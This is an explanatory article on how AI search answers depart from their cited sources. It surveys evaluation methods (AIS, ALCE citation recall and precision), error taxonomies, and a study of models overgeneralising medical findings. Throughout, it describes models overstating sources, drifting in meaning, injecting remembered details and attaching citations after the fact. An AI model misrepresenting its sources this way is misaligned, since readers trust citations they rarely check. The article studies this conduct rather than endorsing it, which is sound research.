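# Do AI answers say what their cited sources say? Overstatement, paraphrase drift and details drawn from memory

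## What does a citation in an AI answer promise?

AI search tools such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot answer questions in prose and cite web pages so that readers can check the answers. Sometimes an answer makes a stronger claim than the page it cites, means something slightly different, or includes a detail that the page lacks. These problems are easy to miss because the page exists, covers the right subject and doesn't contradict the answer. Research on answers with citations is young. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, counted 28 papers on the subject from 2023 and 96 from 2024, and complained that the field had no settled vocabulary.

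Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, took their standard, verifiability, from Wikipedia. They say that citations should fully support every statement about the outside world, and that each citation should support the statement it accompanies. They apply this even to obvious statements, such as "The Pope is Catholic".

### From question to cited answer

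Such tools usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents for a question and a language model writes the answer from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and every passage into vectors of numbers and picked the handful of passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A language model, called the generator, then received the question and those passages and wrote the answer.

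Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, give the example question "When did US break away from England?" The retriever returns numbered passages from articles on American decolonization, decolonization in general and the American Revolution. The model receives an instruction to cite, the passages and the question. In its answer, it cites the first two passages for the statement that the US declared independence on July 2, 1776, and the third for the statement that the Treaty of Paris followed on September 3, 1783.

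The model generates citation markers just as it generates the words around them, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that a marker points to the passage those words are based on. Schreieder and colleagues note that standard RAG does not supply citations; a designer has to add them. Some systems write the answer first and then look for a page to cite for each claim.

### What counts as one claim

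Checking an answer requires choosing a unit to check. The sentence is the simplest choice, but it can hold several claims. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had language models write short biographies, then broke these into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 such facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. FActScore is the share of facts that the source supports, so a sentence with three supported facts and one unsupported fact scores 75%, whereas it would score zero if the whole sentence had to be supported.

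There is no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". It divides easily into one claim per state, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". A method that produces many claims like these will make almost any answer look well sourced.

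Splitting can also strip away context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. A poor splitter returns "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker might then find that Smith opposes regulation of health care and mark the claim false, though the original sentence was accurate. Their system, Claimify, discards material that nobody could verify, then sets aside sentences whose ambiguity the context cannot resolve, and splits only the rest, adding any missing context in brackets. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) study how researchers test detectors of false or ungrounded AI output. They point out that the splitting method sets the denominator of the score, so claim-level scores from different splitters are not directly comparable.

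### Support, contradiction and neither

Suppose the third passage in the independence example reads, "The two sides signed the Treaty of Paris on September 3, 1783, ending the Revolutionary War." A claim can relate to this passage in one of three ways.

- **Support:** "The treaty dates from 1783." A reader could conclude this from the passage alone.
- **Contradiction:** "The two sides signed the treaty in 1781." The claim and the passage cannot both be true.
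- **Neither:** "John Adams signed the treaty for the United States." The passage leaves the matter open.

Fact-checking research has used this division for years. FEVER, a dataset on which Lewis and colleagues tested their system, uses the labels "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info". Other papers call the third kind of claim "neutral", "baseless" or "extrinsic", but the plainest name is *unsupported*.

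Many studies also call a claim "unsupported" when the source contradicts it. Min and colleagues did so, then examined 30 facts from Perplexity that had failed their check. Thirteen contradicted a particular sentence in Wikipedia. For example, Perplexity called a baseball player Pitcher of the Year when, according to Wikipedia, he was Pitcher of the Week. Another seven were missing from Wikipedia, though one would expect to find them there, such as an actress's role in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Min and colleagues classified these seven as "page-level contradiction", even though the facts were only missing.

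### Truth, support and reliance

John Adams did sign the Treaty of Paris, so the claim about him is true even though the passage does not support it. Whether a claim is true, whether its source supports it, and whether the model took it from that source are three separate questions. The third is a question of *reliance*. The treaty's date is enough to distinguish the three.

| What happens | Is the claim true? | Does the source support it? | Did the model take it from the source? |
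|---|---|---|---|
| The passage gives 1783 and the model copies it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The passage gives 1783, but the model recalls the date from training | Yes | Yes | No |
| The passage has a misprint, 1784, and the model copies it | No | Yes | Yes |
| The passage gives no date; the model recalls 1783 and cites the passage anyway | Yes | No | No |

The first two rows look identical on the screen. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point using a question about Germany's capital. A model that answers "Berlin" and cites a page naming Berlin as the capital may have taken the answer from that page, or may have produced it from memory and then cited a page that agreed. The paper's formal definition of reliance requires the source to have a causal effect on the claim, which nobody can establish just by comparing the two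 texts.

Even when given documents, models draw on what they learned in training, their *parametric memory*. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the 2020 system of Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly. Memory and document can mix even within a phrase. In one test, the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway. A retrieved passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* strongly influenced the start of the title, and then its influence faded. The generator could finish the title without the passage, since a version with no retrieval also completed it when given just the words "The Sun".

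Whether a model relied on the page it cites can matter even when the page supports the claim. It may matter little to a reader who opens the page and understands it. But Wallat and colleagues have legal and medical questions in mind, where the documents are hard to follow and a reader may trust that the answer came from the cited page. That reader would be wrong if the model answered from memory.

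All of this assumes that the cited work exists. Citing an invented paper is a different failure and a simpler one to define, since "A cited reference exists or it does not," as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers. Some genuine references always fail to match, so they counted only the excess over the rate before language models came into wide use, and estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 across four collections of papers. A title search can expose most invented references but cannot show whether a real page supports a claim, so the CiteTracer framework, reviewed in *MuninAI* (2026), checks existence and support separately. In principle, a system that cites only pages it has fetched cannot invent a reference. Yet the rise that Zhao and colleagues found was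 steepest from mid-2024, and they suspect that AI search and research assistants contributed to it.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that people can use to judge whether a source supports a statement. A statement *s* that a system supplies with source text *P* is "attributable to identified sources" (AIS) if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

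Under AIS, a statement must have a definite meaning before it can be checked against its source. In the main AIS example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies, "he was 25 years old". On its own, that sentence could be about anyone, so the test applies to a fuller version, that Harrison was 25 when the album was released. The source, a Wikipedia paragraph, gives his birth date (February 1943) and the release date (November 1968) but not his age. AIS allows his age to be worked out from the two dates.

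Other inferences are harder to judge because they depend on knowledge the source doesn't supply. For example, a source lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the statement is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues expect people to disagree about such cases, and had five annotators judge each example.

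The annotators first saw the statement without its source and decided whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and judged whether it supported *all* of the information. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators tend to forgive a vague statement when they can fill its gaps from the source.

In the second step, a statement fails if it is misleadingly worded, omits important context or changes "only slight details", so an overstatement fails AIS just as a flat contradiction does. But each verdict is only yes or no, so a count of failures does not show which kind occurred. AIS also does not assess truth, on the ground that the quality of the source needs its own assessment, and it does not test reliance.

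### Citation recall and citation precision

Human judgement of this kind is slow and expensive. Liu and colleagues had 34 annotators apply the AIS test, which they used to define two citation scores, recall and precision. A month later, Gao and colleagues automated both scores in ALCE, a benchmark with 3,000 questions and large text collections from which a system must retrieve its evidence.

ALCE uses a natural language inference (NLI) model in place of annotators. An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. ALCE's model outputs only a binary score, φ(premise, hypothesis), which is 1 for support and 0 otherwise. Many later studies instead use an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model prompted to check whether the source supports the claim. With either method, the accuracy of the score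 depends on the accuracy of the checker. Metropolitansky and Larson switched to an LLM judge after their NLI model had disagreed with their own labels more often than the LLM did.

ALCE treats each sentence as a statement. Let *s* be a statement and *C* the set of passages it cites.

- **Citation recall** of *s* is 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(all passages in *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its statements.
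- **Citation precision** of a single citation *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0. A citation is irrelevant if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the other passages in *C*, *s*) = 1. In words, it does not support the statement alone, and the rest manage without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

Precision is measured to catch indiscriminate citing. Liu and colleagues observe that an answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall.

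Here is a small worked case, an answer of three sentences with five citations.

| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US declared independence in July 1776. | A gives the date; B is a general history without it | 1 | A: 1, B: 0 |
| The two sides signed a treaty in September 1783, and Congress ratified it in January 1784. | C covers the signing; D covers the ratification | 1 | C: 1, D: 1 |
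| The treaty ended all disputes between the two countries. | E reports only that the treaty ended the war | 0 | E: 0 |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. Passages C and D count because the second statement needs both. Passage B adds nothing to A, so it lowers precision.

The third statement is an overstatement and scores zero. It would also score zero if it gave the wrong year for the treaty, or if E were a page on an unrelated subject. Another limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that φ has no value for partial support. If B confirmed the year 1776 but not the month, a human judge could give it some credit, but ALCE would still classify it as irrelevant.

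Neither score measures truth, so ALCE grades correctness separately, by comparing answers with reference answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer one set of factual questions from memory, then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. ChatGPT gave 38.3% of the expected short answers this way, compared with 40.4% when it was given the passages before answering. Citation recall was 26.7% instead of 73.6%. The answers from memory were often right, but the passages attached to them usually didn't fully support them. These figures are for 2023 models and are out of date, but they illustrate how one answer can be about as accurate as another and much harder to verify.

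Current measures of citation quality come from AIS and ALCE. Schreieder and colleagues found 300 different metrics in the 134 papers they reviewed, and ALCE was one of only two evaluation frameworks that more than one study had used. Newer audits assess more than support. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which covers ten models, scores each citation on how faithful the answer is to the source, whether the source was suitable to cite, and whether the source's purpose fits what the user wanted.

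## How can a claim depart from its source without contradicting it?

The sentence below is invented, and so is the drug. Suppose it comes from the abstract of a paper on a small migraine trial:

> In our 12-week trial with 40 adults, those taking calvorin had fewer migraines than those taking a placebo, so the drug may prevent migraines in some adults.

The sentence contains a result (fewer migraines in the trial) and a conclusion (calvorin may prevent migraines in some adults). An AI answer might cite the abstract for any of these six claims.

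| Version | Claim in the answer | Does the source imply the claim? | Does the claim imply the source's conclusion? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair paraphrase | Calvorin might prevent migraines in some adults. | Yes | Yes | Support |
| Overstatement | Calvorin prevents migraines in adults. | No | Yes | Neither |
| Paraphrase drift | Calvorin may relieve migraines in some adults. | No | No | Neither |
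| Injected detail | Calvorin, originally a blood-pressure drug, may prevent migraines in some adults. | No | Yes | Neither |
| Misattribution | Drug regulators concluded that calvorin may prevent migraines in some adults. | No | No | Neither |
| Contradiction | In the trial, adults taking calvorin had more migraines than those taking a placebo. | No, it rules the claim out | No | Contradiction |

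Four quite different errors end up with the label "neither".

### The logic of each departure

An *overstatement* makes the source's point more strongly than the source does, in certainty, scope, causality or size. Logicians call one claim stronger than another when it implies the other but the other does not imply it. Here the answer has dropped "may" and "some". If calvorin prevents migraines in adults, it may prevent them in some adults. The reverse doesn't follow, because a drug that may work in some people may not work at all.

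*Paraphrase drift* changes a claim's meaning without making it stronger. For example, a source might say that a drug prevents migraines, meaning that it reduces the number of attacks, and an answer might say that the drug relieves them, meaning that it makes an attack hurt less. Neither claim implies the other, since a drug like ibuprofen can relieve a headache without preventing the next one. But the two verbs are close enough that a writer could swap them without noticing.

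The injected detail is a separate proposition added to the source's conclusion. If S is that conclusion and Q is the drug's history, the answer claims "S and Q", which implies S but is not implied by S alone. An overstatement has the same one-way relation to its source, so an NLI model should return "neither" for both. Running the model again with the two texts swapped would in principle separate drift from overstatement, since of the two only the overstated claim implies the source's conclusion, but it would not separate overstatement from an injected detail.

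Splitting the claim into atomic facts separates the unsupported one, "Calvorin was originally a blood-pressure drug", from the rest, which is supported. "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" can't be split this way, because it contains only one fact, and that fact is stronger than the source supports.

Calling the detail "injected" also assumes that it came from the model's memory. *Parametric injection* means placing content from memory under a citation, whether or not the cited source contains it. The model may have drawn the detail that calvorin began as a blood-pressure drug from memory. But it may also have taken it from another retrieved page and cited the wrong one, or made it up, and the sentence would be the same in each case.

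Even the fair paraphrase could come from memory, like the answer "Berlin" in the example from Wallat and colleagues. A citation is *post-rationalised* when a model draws a claim from memory and a source is then matched to it. The table has no row for this case because its entries would match those for the fair paraphrase. The source fully supports the claim in both cases, and only the claim's origin differs.

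A misattribution keeps the content but credits it to the wrong person, study or thing. "Regulators concluded that the drug works" and "the drug works" don't imply each other, because regulators can be wrong and a drug can work without any regulator having looked at it. By this test, misattribution belongs with drift. It is still worth a separate name because only the credit has to be corrected and the content can stay.

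### Where the scheme strains

"Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" is a generic statement, one that gives no number or proportion. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although only female ducks do, and "mosquitoes carry malaria" although most mosquitoes don't. A reader could therefore take the calvorin claim to mean "in at least some adults" or the much stronger "in most adults".

A generic claim also doesn't imply any particular result. A drug that works in general can still do badly in a trial of 40 people by chance. That is why the table compares claims with the source's conclusion instead of its result. If the abstract had reported only the result, neither the generic claim nor the source would strictly imply the other, and the scheme would classify the claim as drift. Most people would rightly call it an overstatement, because the answer extends a finding about 40 people to everyone. Classifying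 it correctly requires the definition, which includes scope, as well as the implication test.

The word "may" is harder to interpret because it can describe either the drug or the state of the evidence. If "calvorin may prevent migraines" means only that prevention is possible, then "calvorin prevents migraines" implies it. But researchers who write "may" usually also mean that the evidence does not settle the matter, and an answer that presents prevention as established conflicts with that. "Calvorin does not prevent migraines" seems to contradict the original sentence too, yet the researchers could be right that their evidence leaves the possibility open even if the drug does nothing.

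An answer can also depart from its source by presenting an opinion as fact. "Dr Smith believes that calvorin works" and "calvorin works" do not imply each other, since Smith could be wrong, and the drug could work without Smith believing it. But an answer that leaves out "Dr Smith believes" states the same point with more certainty than the source does, so it makes sense to treat it as an overstatement.

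The most common borderline case is a claim that drops a condition stated in its source. If dropping the condition makes the claim stronger, the claim is an overstatement. Dropping a condition does not always have this effect, as three more invented examples show.

- "Calvorin helps all adults with high blood pressure" becomes "Calvorin helps all adults". The new claim implies the old one and covers more people. It is an overstatement.
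- "Half of the women in the trial improved" becomes "Half of the people in the trial improved". Neither implies the other, because the men may have done better or worse. It is drift.
- "At least three women in the trial improved" becomes "At least three people in the trial improved". The new claim is weaker, and the source supports it.

### How published schemes label the same errors

Many of the labels researchers use for cited answers come from work on summarisation, in which a model condenses a single document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) divided unsupported content, which they called hallucination, into two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones add material that is not in it. One of their documents was a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate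 for mayor of London. One system's summary included the words "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor but did not confirm that he had held it, so the hallucination was intrinsic. Another system dated the election to 2016, which was extrinsic because the date was correct but not in the article.

Some later papers narrowed "intrinsic" to mean "contradictory". *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and gives the example of an earthquake that the source dates to 2020 and the summary to 2015. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also reserve "intrinsic" for contradiction in *FaithBench*, a benchmark of summaries by ten language models. Under this definition, "former London mayor" is hard to classify, because the article does not contradict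 it but all of its elements come from the article. Rates of "intrinsic" error from different papers may therefore measure different things.

A different approach is to label the part of the statement that is wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, distinguish errors in the relation a sentence expresses, in the people or things involved, and in circumstances such as time and place. Four further labels cover faulty references, faulty links between statements, information from outside the article, and grammar too broken to interpret. Circumstances include dates and modality, which words like "may" express. If an article reports that a vaccine won approval in 2019, a summary that gives 2014 makes a circumstance error. So does a summary that changes "may win approval" to "will win approval". These labels locate the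 mistake within the sentence, but they don't distinguish an overstatement from a contradiction.

*TofuEval* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) classifies errors in summaries of broadcast interviews and council meetings, where speakers hedge and give opinions. A travel expert said he thought the airlines had forfeited their right to operate without government intervention, and a summary presented this as fact, an error the paper labels "stating opinion as fact". Another summary reported that a judge "has allowed" failing students to graduate, when the ruling only *could* allow it, which is labelled a "tense/modality error". Both errors overstate certainty. A third label, "nuanced meaning shift", is close to drift and covers changes such as "make a request" in place of "make a recommendation".

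None of these labels is specifically about scope. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), which classifies faulty citations in scientific papers, includes the label "over-generalization" for citing text that expands a specific finding into a broader, unjustified claim. Dropping the word "some" from a finding would fit this label. The paper also uses "partial evidence" for cases where the source supports only part of the claim, which describes well a claim with an injected detail.

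*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 answers and summaries, classifies problems by whether the content conflicts with the source or is "baseless", and by whether the problem is evident or subtle. A "subtle conflict" need not be a contradiction. In one example, a reviewer complained that a restaurant was always crowded, and the model wrote that it was "located in a crowded area". This is drift, because a crowded restaurant can be in a quiet area. "Subtle baseless information" includes a recipe in which "onions" became "cooked onions".

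These schemes also differ on whether they count a true addition as an error. Niu and colleagues do, but they tag it "implicit truth" so that others can exclude it. The tag appears on 1,928 of their 14,289 marked passages, or 13.5%. Tang and colleagues exempt common knowledge. Bao and colleagues call an addition "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logical reasoning supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They call other clear errors "unwanted", and use "questionable" where people may reasonably disagree about whether there is an error.

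The choice of which content to count affects how models rank. Among the difficult summaries that Bao and colleagues selected, 49% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, contained unwanted content, which placed the model fourth of ten. When questionable and benign content also counted, the figure rose to 84% and the model fell to joint seventh.

Taken literally, the definitions could label a contradiction of the source benign, because they take truth into account. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell and a summary that says water is odourless. The summary contradicts the passage but is true, and the definition of "unwanted" excludes benign errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes "unwanted" more simply, as contradictory or unsupported information. Without that exclusion, a true addition could fit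 both labels.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors by cause, unlike the labels so far, which concern the text, or the text and the facts. It lists 16 types and assigns each to the stage of the RAG system that produced it. "Fabricated content" has no basis in the retrieved text or in outside evidence. For example, a model added a history of Parkinson's disease that was not in the patient's hospital record. "Parametric overreliance" means that the model used its own knowledge instead of the documents. In the paper's example, a user asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give, and the model worked out a figure of $85 million from an acquisition, some financing, an investment and a restructuring.

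This distinction matters to anyone trying to repair a system, but it is hard to apply from outside it. Leung and colleagues attribute the $85 million to the model's general knowledge of finance, but someone who saw only the answer could as easily call it a fabrication or a misreading of the documents. Leung and colleagues also expect several of these types to occur together.

The table below applies each scheme's definitions to three of the calvorin claims. It also includes *Verified Misguidance* for comparison, and the next part of this section explains that paper's five-level scale. Some claims don't fit any of a scheme's definitions exactly, so the table places them under the closest one.

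| Scheme | Main labels | Overstatement ("prevents") | Drift ("relieve") | Injected detail ("originally a blood-pressure drug") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Intrinsic, extrinsic | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Pagnoni and colleagues | Relation, entity, circumstance, coreference, discourse link, out of article, grammar | Circumstance | Relation | Out of article |
| Niu and colleagues | Evident or subtle conflict; evident or subtle baseless information | Subtle conflict | Subtle conflict | Evident baseless information |
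| Tang and colleagues | Extrinsic information, misreferencing, opinion as fact, reasoning, tense/modality, contradiction, nuanced meaning shift | Tense/modality | Nuanced meaning shift | Extrinsic information |
| Bao and colleagues | Benign, questionable, unwanted | Questionable or unwanted | Questionable or unwanted | Benign if true and welcome, otherwise unwanted |
| Leung and colleagues | 16 causes, including misinterpretation, fabricated content and parametric overreliance | Misinterpretation | Misinterpretation | Parametric overreliance or fabricated content |
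| *How Are Citations Wrong?* | Opposite, over-generalization, over-specific, partial evidence, no evidence, numeric error, entity error, tortured phrase | Over-generalization | No evidence | Partial evidence |
| *Verified Misguidance* | Supported, amplified, contradicted, misattributed, fabricated | Amplified | Misattributed | Supported or amplified |

Only some of the schemes label overstatement and drift separately, and their treatment of details drawn from memory ranges from an error to an acceptable addition. Belikova and Rykov treat a detector's score as a property of both the detector and the benchmark, because the benchmark's labels and annotation rules determine what the detector has to find. Two detectors with the same score on different benchmarks may therefore be good at finding different things.

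### Amplified or contradicted?

*Verified Misguidance* applies its five-level scale to the CiteTrace dataset (unrelated to the CiteTracer framework). An LLM judge compares a cited passage from the answer, usually two sentences long, with the text of the cited page and chooses a level.

- **Supported (5):** the claim is present in the source and consistent with it.
- **Amplified (4):** the source contains the claim, but the answer presents it with "materially greater certainty, scope, or generality".
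- **Contradicted (3):** the source concludes or argues the opposite.
- **Misattributed (2):** the claim comes from a tangential part of the source, or the answer ties it to a context that the source does not address.
- **Fabricated (1):** the claim is not in the source at all.

These definitions come from the paper's table of labels, and under them "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" would be an amplified claim. But a passage in the same appendix describes "Contradicted" as "a hedged claim presented as unconditional or reversed", which makes the calvorin claim a contradiction. The passage also describes "Amplified" as the omission of a critical qualifier. Since the omitted "may" is both a hedge and a qualifier, the claim fits both labels.

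Like the table, the judge's instructions put the removal of words such as "may" and "suggests" under "Amplified", so the published counts should follow that definition. Still, the conflicting description is understandable, because removing "may" only strengthens the claim if the word means "possibly", but denies part of what the researchers wrote if it means "nobody knows yet".

An overstatement can also contradict a different sentence in the same source. In one example from Niu and colleagues, a passage on 3D ultrasounds recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for good pictures and adds that the best come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised booking between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". This overstates the recommendation by changing "good" to "best". It also contradicts the sentence about the best weeks, and Niu and colleagues label it an evident conflict.

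A workable rule is that an answer overstates its source when it claims more than the source does, and also contradicts it when the source rules out the stronger claim. Had the calvorin abstract added that the drug did nothing for men, "Calvorin prevents migraines in all adults" would be both an overstatement and a contradiction. A checker who read only the abstract's first sentence would miss the contradiction, so the label can depend on how much of the source the checker reads.

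The CiteTrace scale has no fixed grade for injected details. The judge grades the main claim and is instructed to disregard minor extras, so the blood-pressure detail could well pass as "Supported". An added figure or procedural step that materially changes the claim makes it "Amplified". If the main claim is missing from the source, the citation is "Fabricated", even when the claim is true. *Verified Misguidance* describes an answer about YOLO v1, an image-recognition system, that gave layer counts for its network and cited a tutorial containing none of them. The paper discusses the case under the heading "Misattribution" and notes that the facts are correct but belong to another source, yet the score is 1, "Fabricated". On this scale, "Fabricated" means that the main claim is absent from the cited page, whether or not anyone made it up.

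### Is a contradiction worse than the quieter departures?

If the source is right, a claim that contradicts it must be false, which is not so for the other departures. An unsupported claim may well be true, as the 2016 election date was. Maynez and colleagues argued that unsupported content is acceptable if it is factual and improves a summary, pointing out that a good sports report draws on an understanding of the game. On this view, a measure should not penalise a helpful date as heavily as a reversed trial result.

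That argument depends on the additions being true, but in 2020 Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. That figure is out of date, because today's models contain far more factual information than those systems did. Niu and colleagues still argue for strictness because models are prone to mistakes in detailed facts, partly because their training data goes out of date, and because RAG systems usually instruct them not to state facts without support. A reader who sees a citation has no reason to suspect that one detail in the sentence came from somewhere else.

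The failure count in *Verified Misguidance* is hard to accept as a measure of how badly an answer misleads. It includes "Misattributed" and "Fabricated" citations, because the reader cannot verify the claim from the source, but excludes "Contradicted" and "Amplified" ones, because the source contains the claim in some form. An answer that reverses a trial's findings therefore passes, while the correct description of YOLO v1 fails. There is a case for treating a contradiction as the less serious error, since a reader who opens the page can discover it. But that assumes readers open the page, and the paper's opening premise is that they rarely do.

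Niu and colleagues rank errors in almost the opposite order, treating evident conflicts and evident baseless information as the more severe types, though they define evident conflicts partly by how easy they are to verify. They rank errors by the size of the discrepancy, whereas the CiteTrace threshold depends on whether the reader could correct it.

Departures that don't contradict the source are more common than contradictions. In CiteTrace, amplified citations outnumber contradicted ones by more than six to one, and in RAGTruth, baseless information is much more common than information that conflicts with the source. A system that never contradicted its sources could therefore still mislead its users often.

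Neither view determines how serious a particular error is, because that depends on what the reader does with the claim. An answer that gives the length of the calvorin trial as 10 weeks instead of 12 contradicts the abstract, but the error would make no difference to most patients. "Calvorin prevents migraines in adults" need not contradict anything, yet it could persuade someone to give up a treatment that works. Pagnoni and colleagues warn that factual errors are not all equally important, and Tang and colleagues list the equal weighting of errors among the limitations of their own benchmark. But weighting errors by their consequences would require knowing who was asking, as well as the claim and its source, since the two-week difference could matter a good deal to a researcher planning the next trial.

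## How do answers overstate what a source says?

Overstatement takes at least six common forms. For each one, the table pairs a source sentence with an overstated version. The first pair paraphrases a chest X-ray report and a model's rewording of it, both in *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The next three paraphrase medical abstracts and model summaries from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025). The last two again use calvorin, the invented migraine drug.

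| Form | Source | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost hedge | Chronic lung disease may explain the extra space behind the breastbone. | Chronic lung disease explains the extra space behind the breastbone. |
| Wider population | After a hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients on aspirin had more blood clots than patients on enoxaparin. | Enoxaparin prevents clots better than aspirin after a hip or knee replacement. |
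| Correlation turned into cause | Among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each healthy factor was associated with a slightly lower risk of type 2 diabetes. | For these women, each healthy choice significantly lowers the risk. |
| Past result turned into general truth | Drinking caffeinated coffee did not result in significantly more early heartbeats. | Drinking caffeinated coffee does not significantly increase early heartbeats. |
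| Larger effect | People taking calvorin had one fewer migraine a month. | People taking calvorin had far fewer migraines. |
| Opinion or inference stated as fact | The researchers suspect that calvorin works by narrowing blood vessels. | Calvorin works by narrowing blood vessels. |

One sentence often overstates its source in several ways. The diabetes summary turns an association into a cause, switches to the present tense, and uses "significantly", which makes the effect sound bigger because many readers take it to mean "by a lot". A causal verb is not always an overstatement. The coffee abstract itself uses causal language ("result in"), so a summary can do the same without overstating the claim.

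Turning a finding into advice is closely related to these six. According to one abstract, the findings had "immediate implications for government communicators", but Claude 2's summary suggested that communicators "should consider" more formal designs. Researchers may have good reasons not to make a recommendation, such as cost or doubts about the evidence.

### Ten models, 4,900 summaries

In the best-known study of this problem, Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals, 100 from four multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, and 100 full-length clinical articles. Ten models wrote 4,300 summaries of the abstracts and 600 of the articles. Four of the models were already old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA 2 70B and Claude 2. The other six were tested in March 2025: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.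 Newer models have since replaced all ten.

The study used three prompts, though not with every model. The simple prompt was just a request for a summary. The systematic prompt added the phrase "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step". The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

Two coders then classified every original and every summary. They labelled a text "generalised" if its claims about results included at least one of the following, and "restricted" if not.

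- A generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A result in the present tense.
- A recommendation.

A third coder, who did not know where the texts came from, classified 100 of them. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect).

Peters and Chin-Yee defined overgeneralisation in two ways. A *specific* overgeneralisation is a restricted original with a generalised summary. The *overall* figure is the number of generalised summaries minus the number of generalised originals. It is a net figure, because some summaries narrow what the original generalised:

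overall = specific overgeneralisations − specific undergeneralisations

For example, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts made generalised claims, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries under the simple prompt. The net increase of 45 consists of 48 summaries that broadened a restricted abstract, minus 3 that narrowed a generalised one.

The next table gives the specific overgeneralisations per 100 medical abstracts for the six newer models.

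| Model | Simple prompt | Systematic prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Across all ten models, the odds that a summary was generalised were twice the odds for an abstract. The difference was significant for six models, but not for GPT-3.5 Turbo or the three Claude models. Odds ratios can make a change sound larger than it is. LLaMA 3.3's odds were 39 times those of the abstracts, but under the simple prompt 89% of its summaries were generalised, compared with 20% of the abstracts, or about four and a half times as often.

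Peters and Chin-Yee also concluded that newer models tended to do worse, though with exceptions. On the medical abstracts with the simple prompt, the overall figure rose from 31 for LLaMA 2 to 69 for LLaMA 3.3, and from −1 for Claude 2 to 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But ChatGPT-4.5 (21) and DeepSeek (26) both did better than GPT-4 Turbo (30).

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple prompt (odds ratio 1.90). The result only just passed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.020, against a cut-off of 0.025), and the models varied widely. The number of generalised summaries more than doubled for DeepSeek, barely changed for LLaMA 3.3, and fell for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

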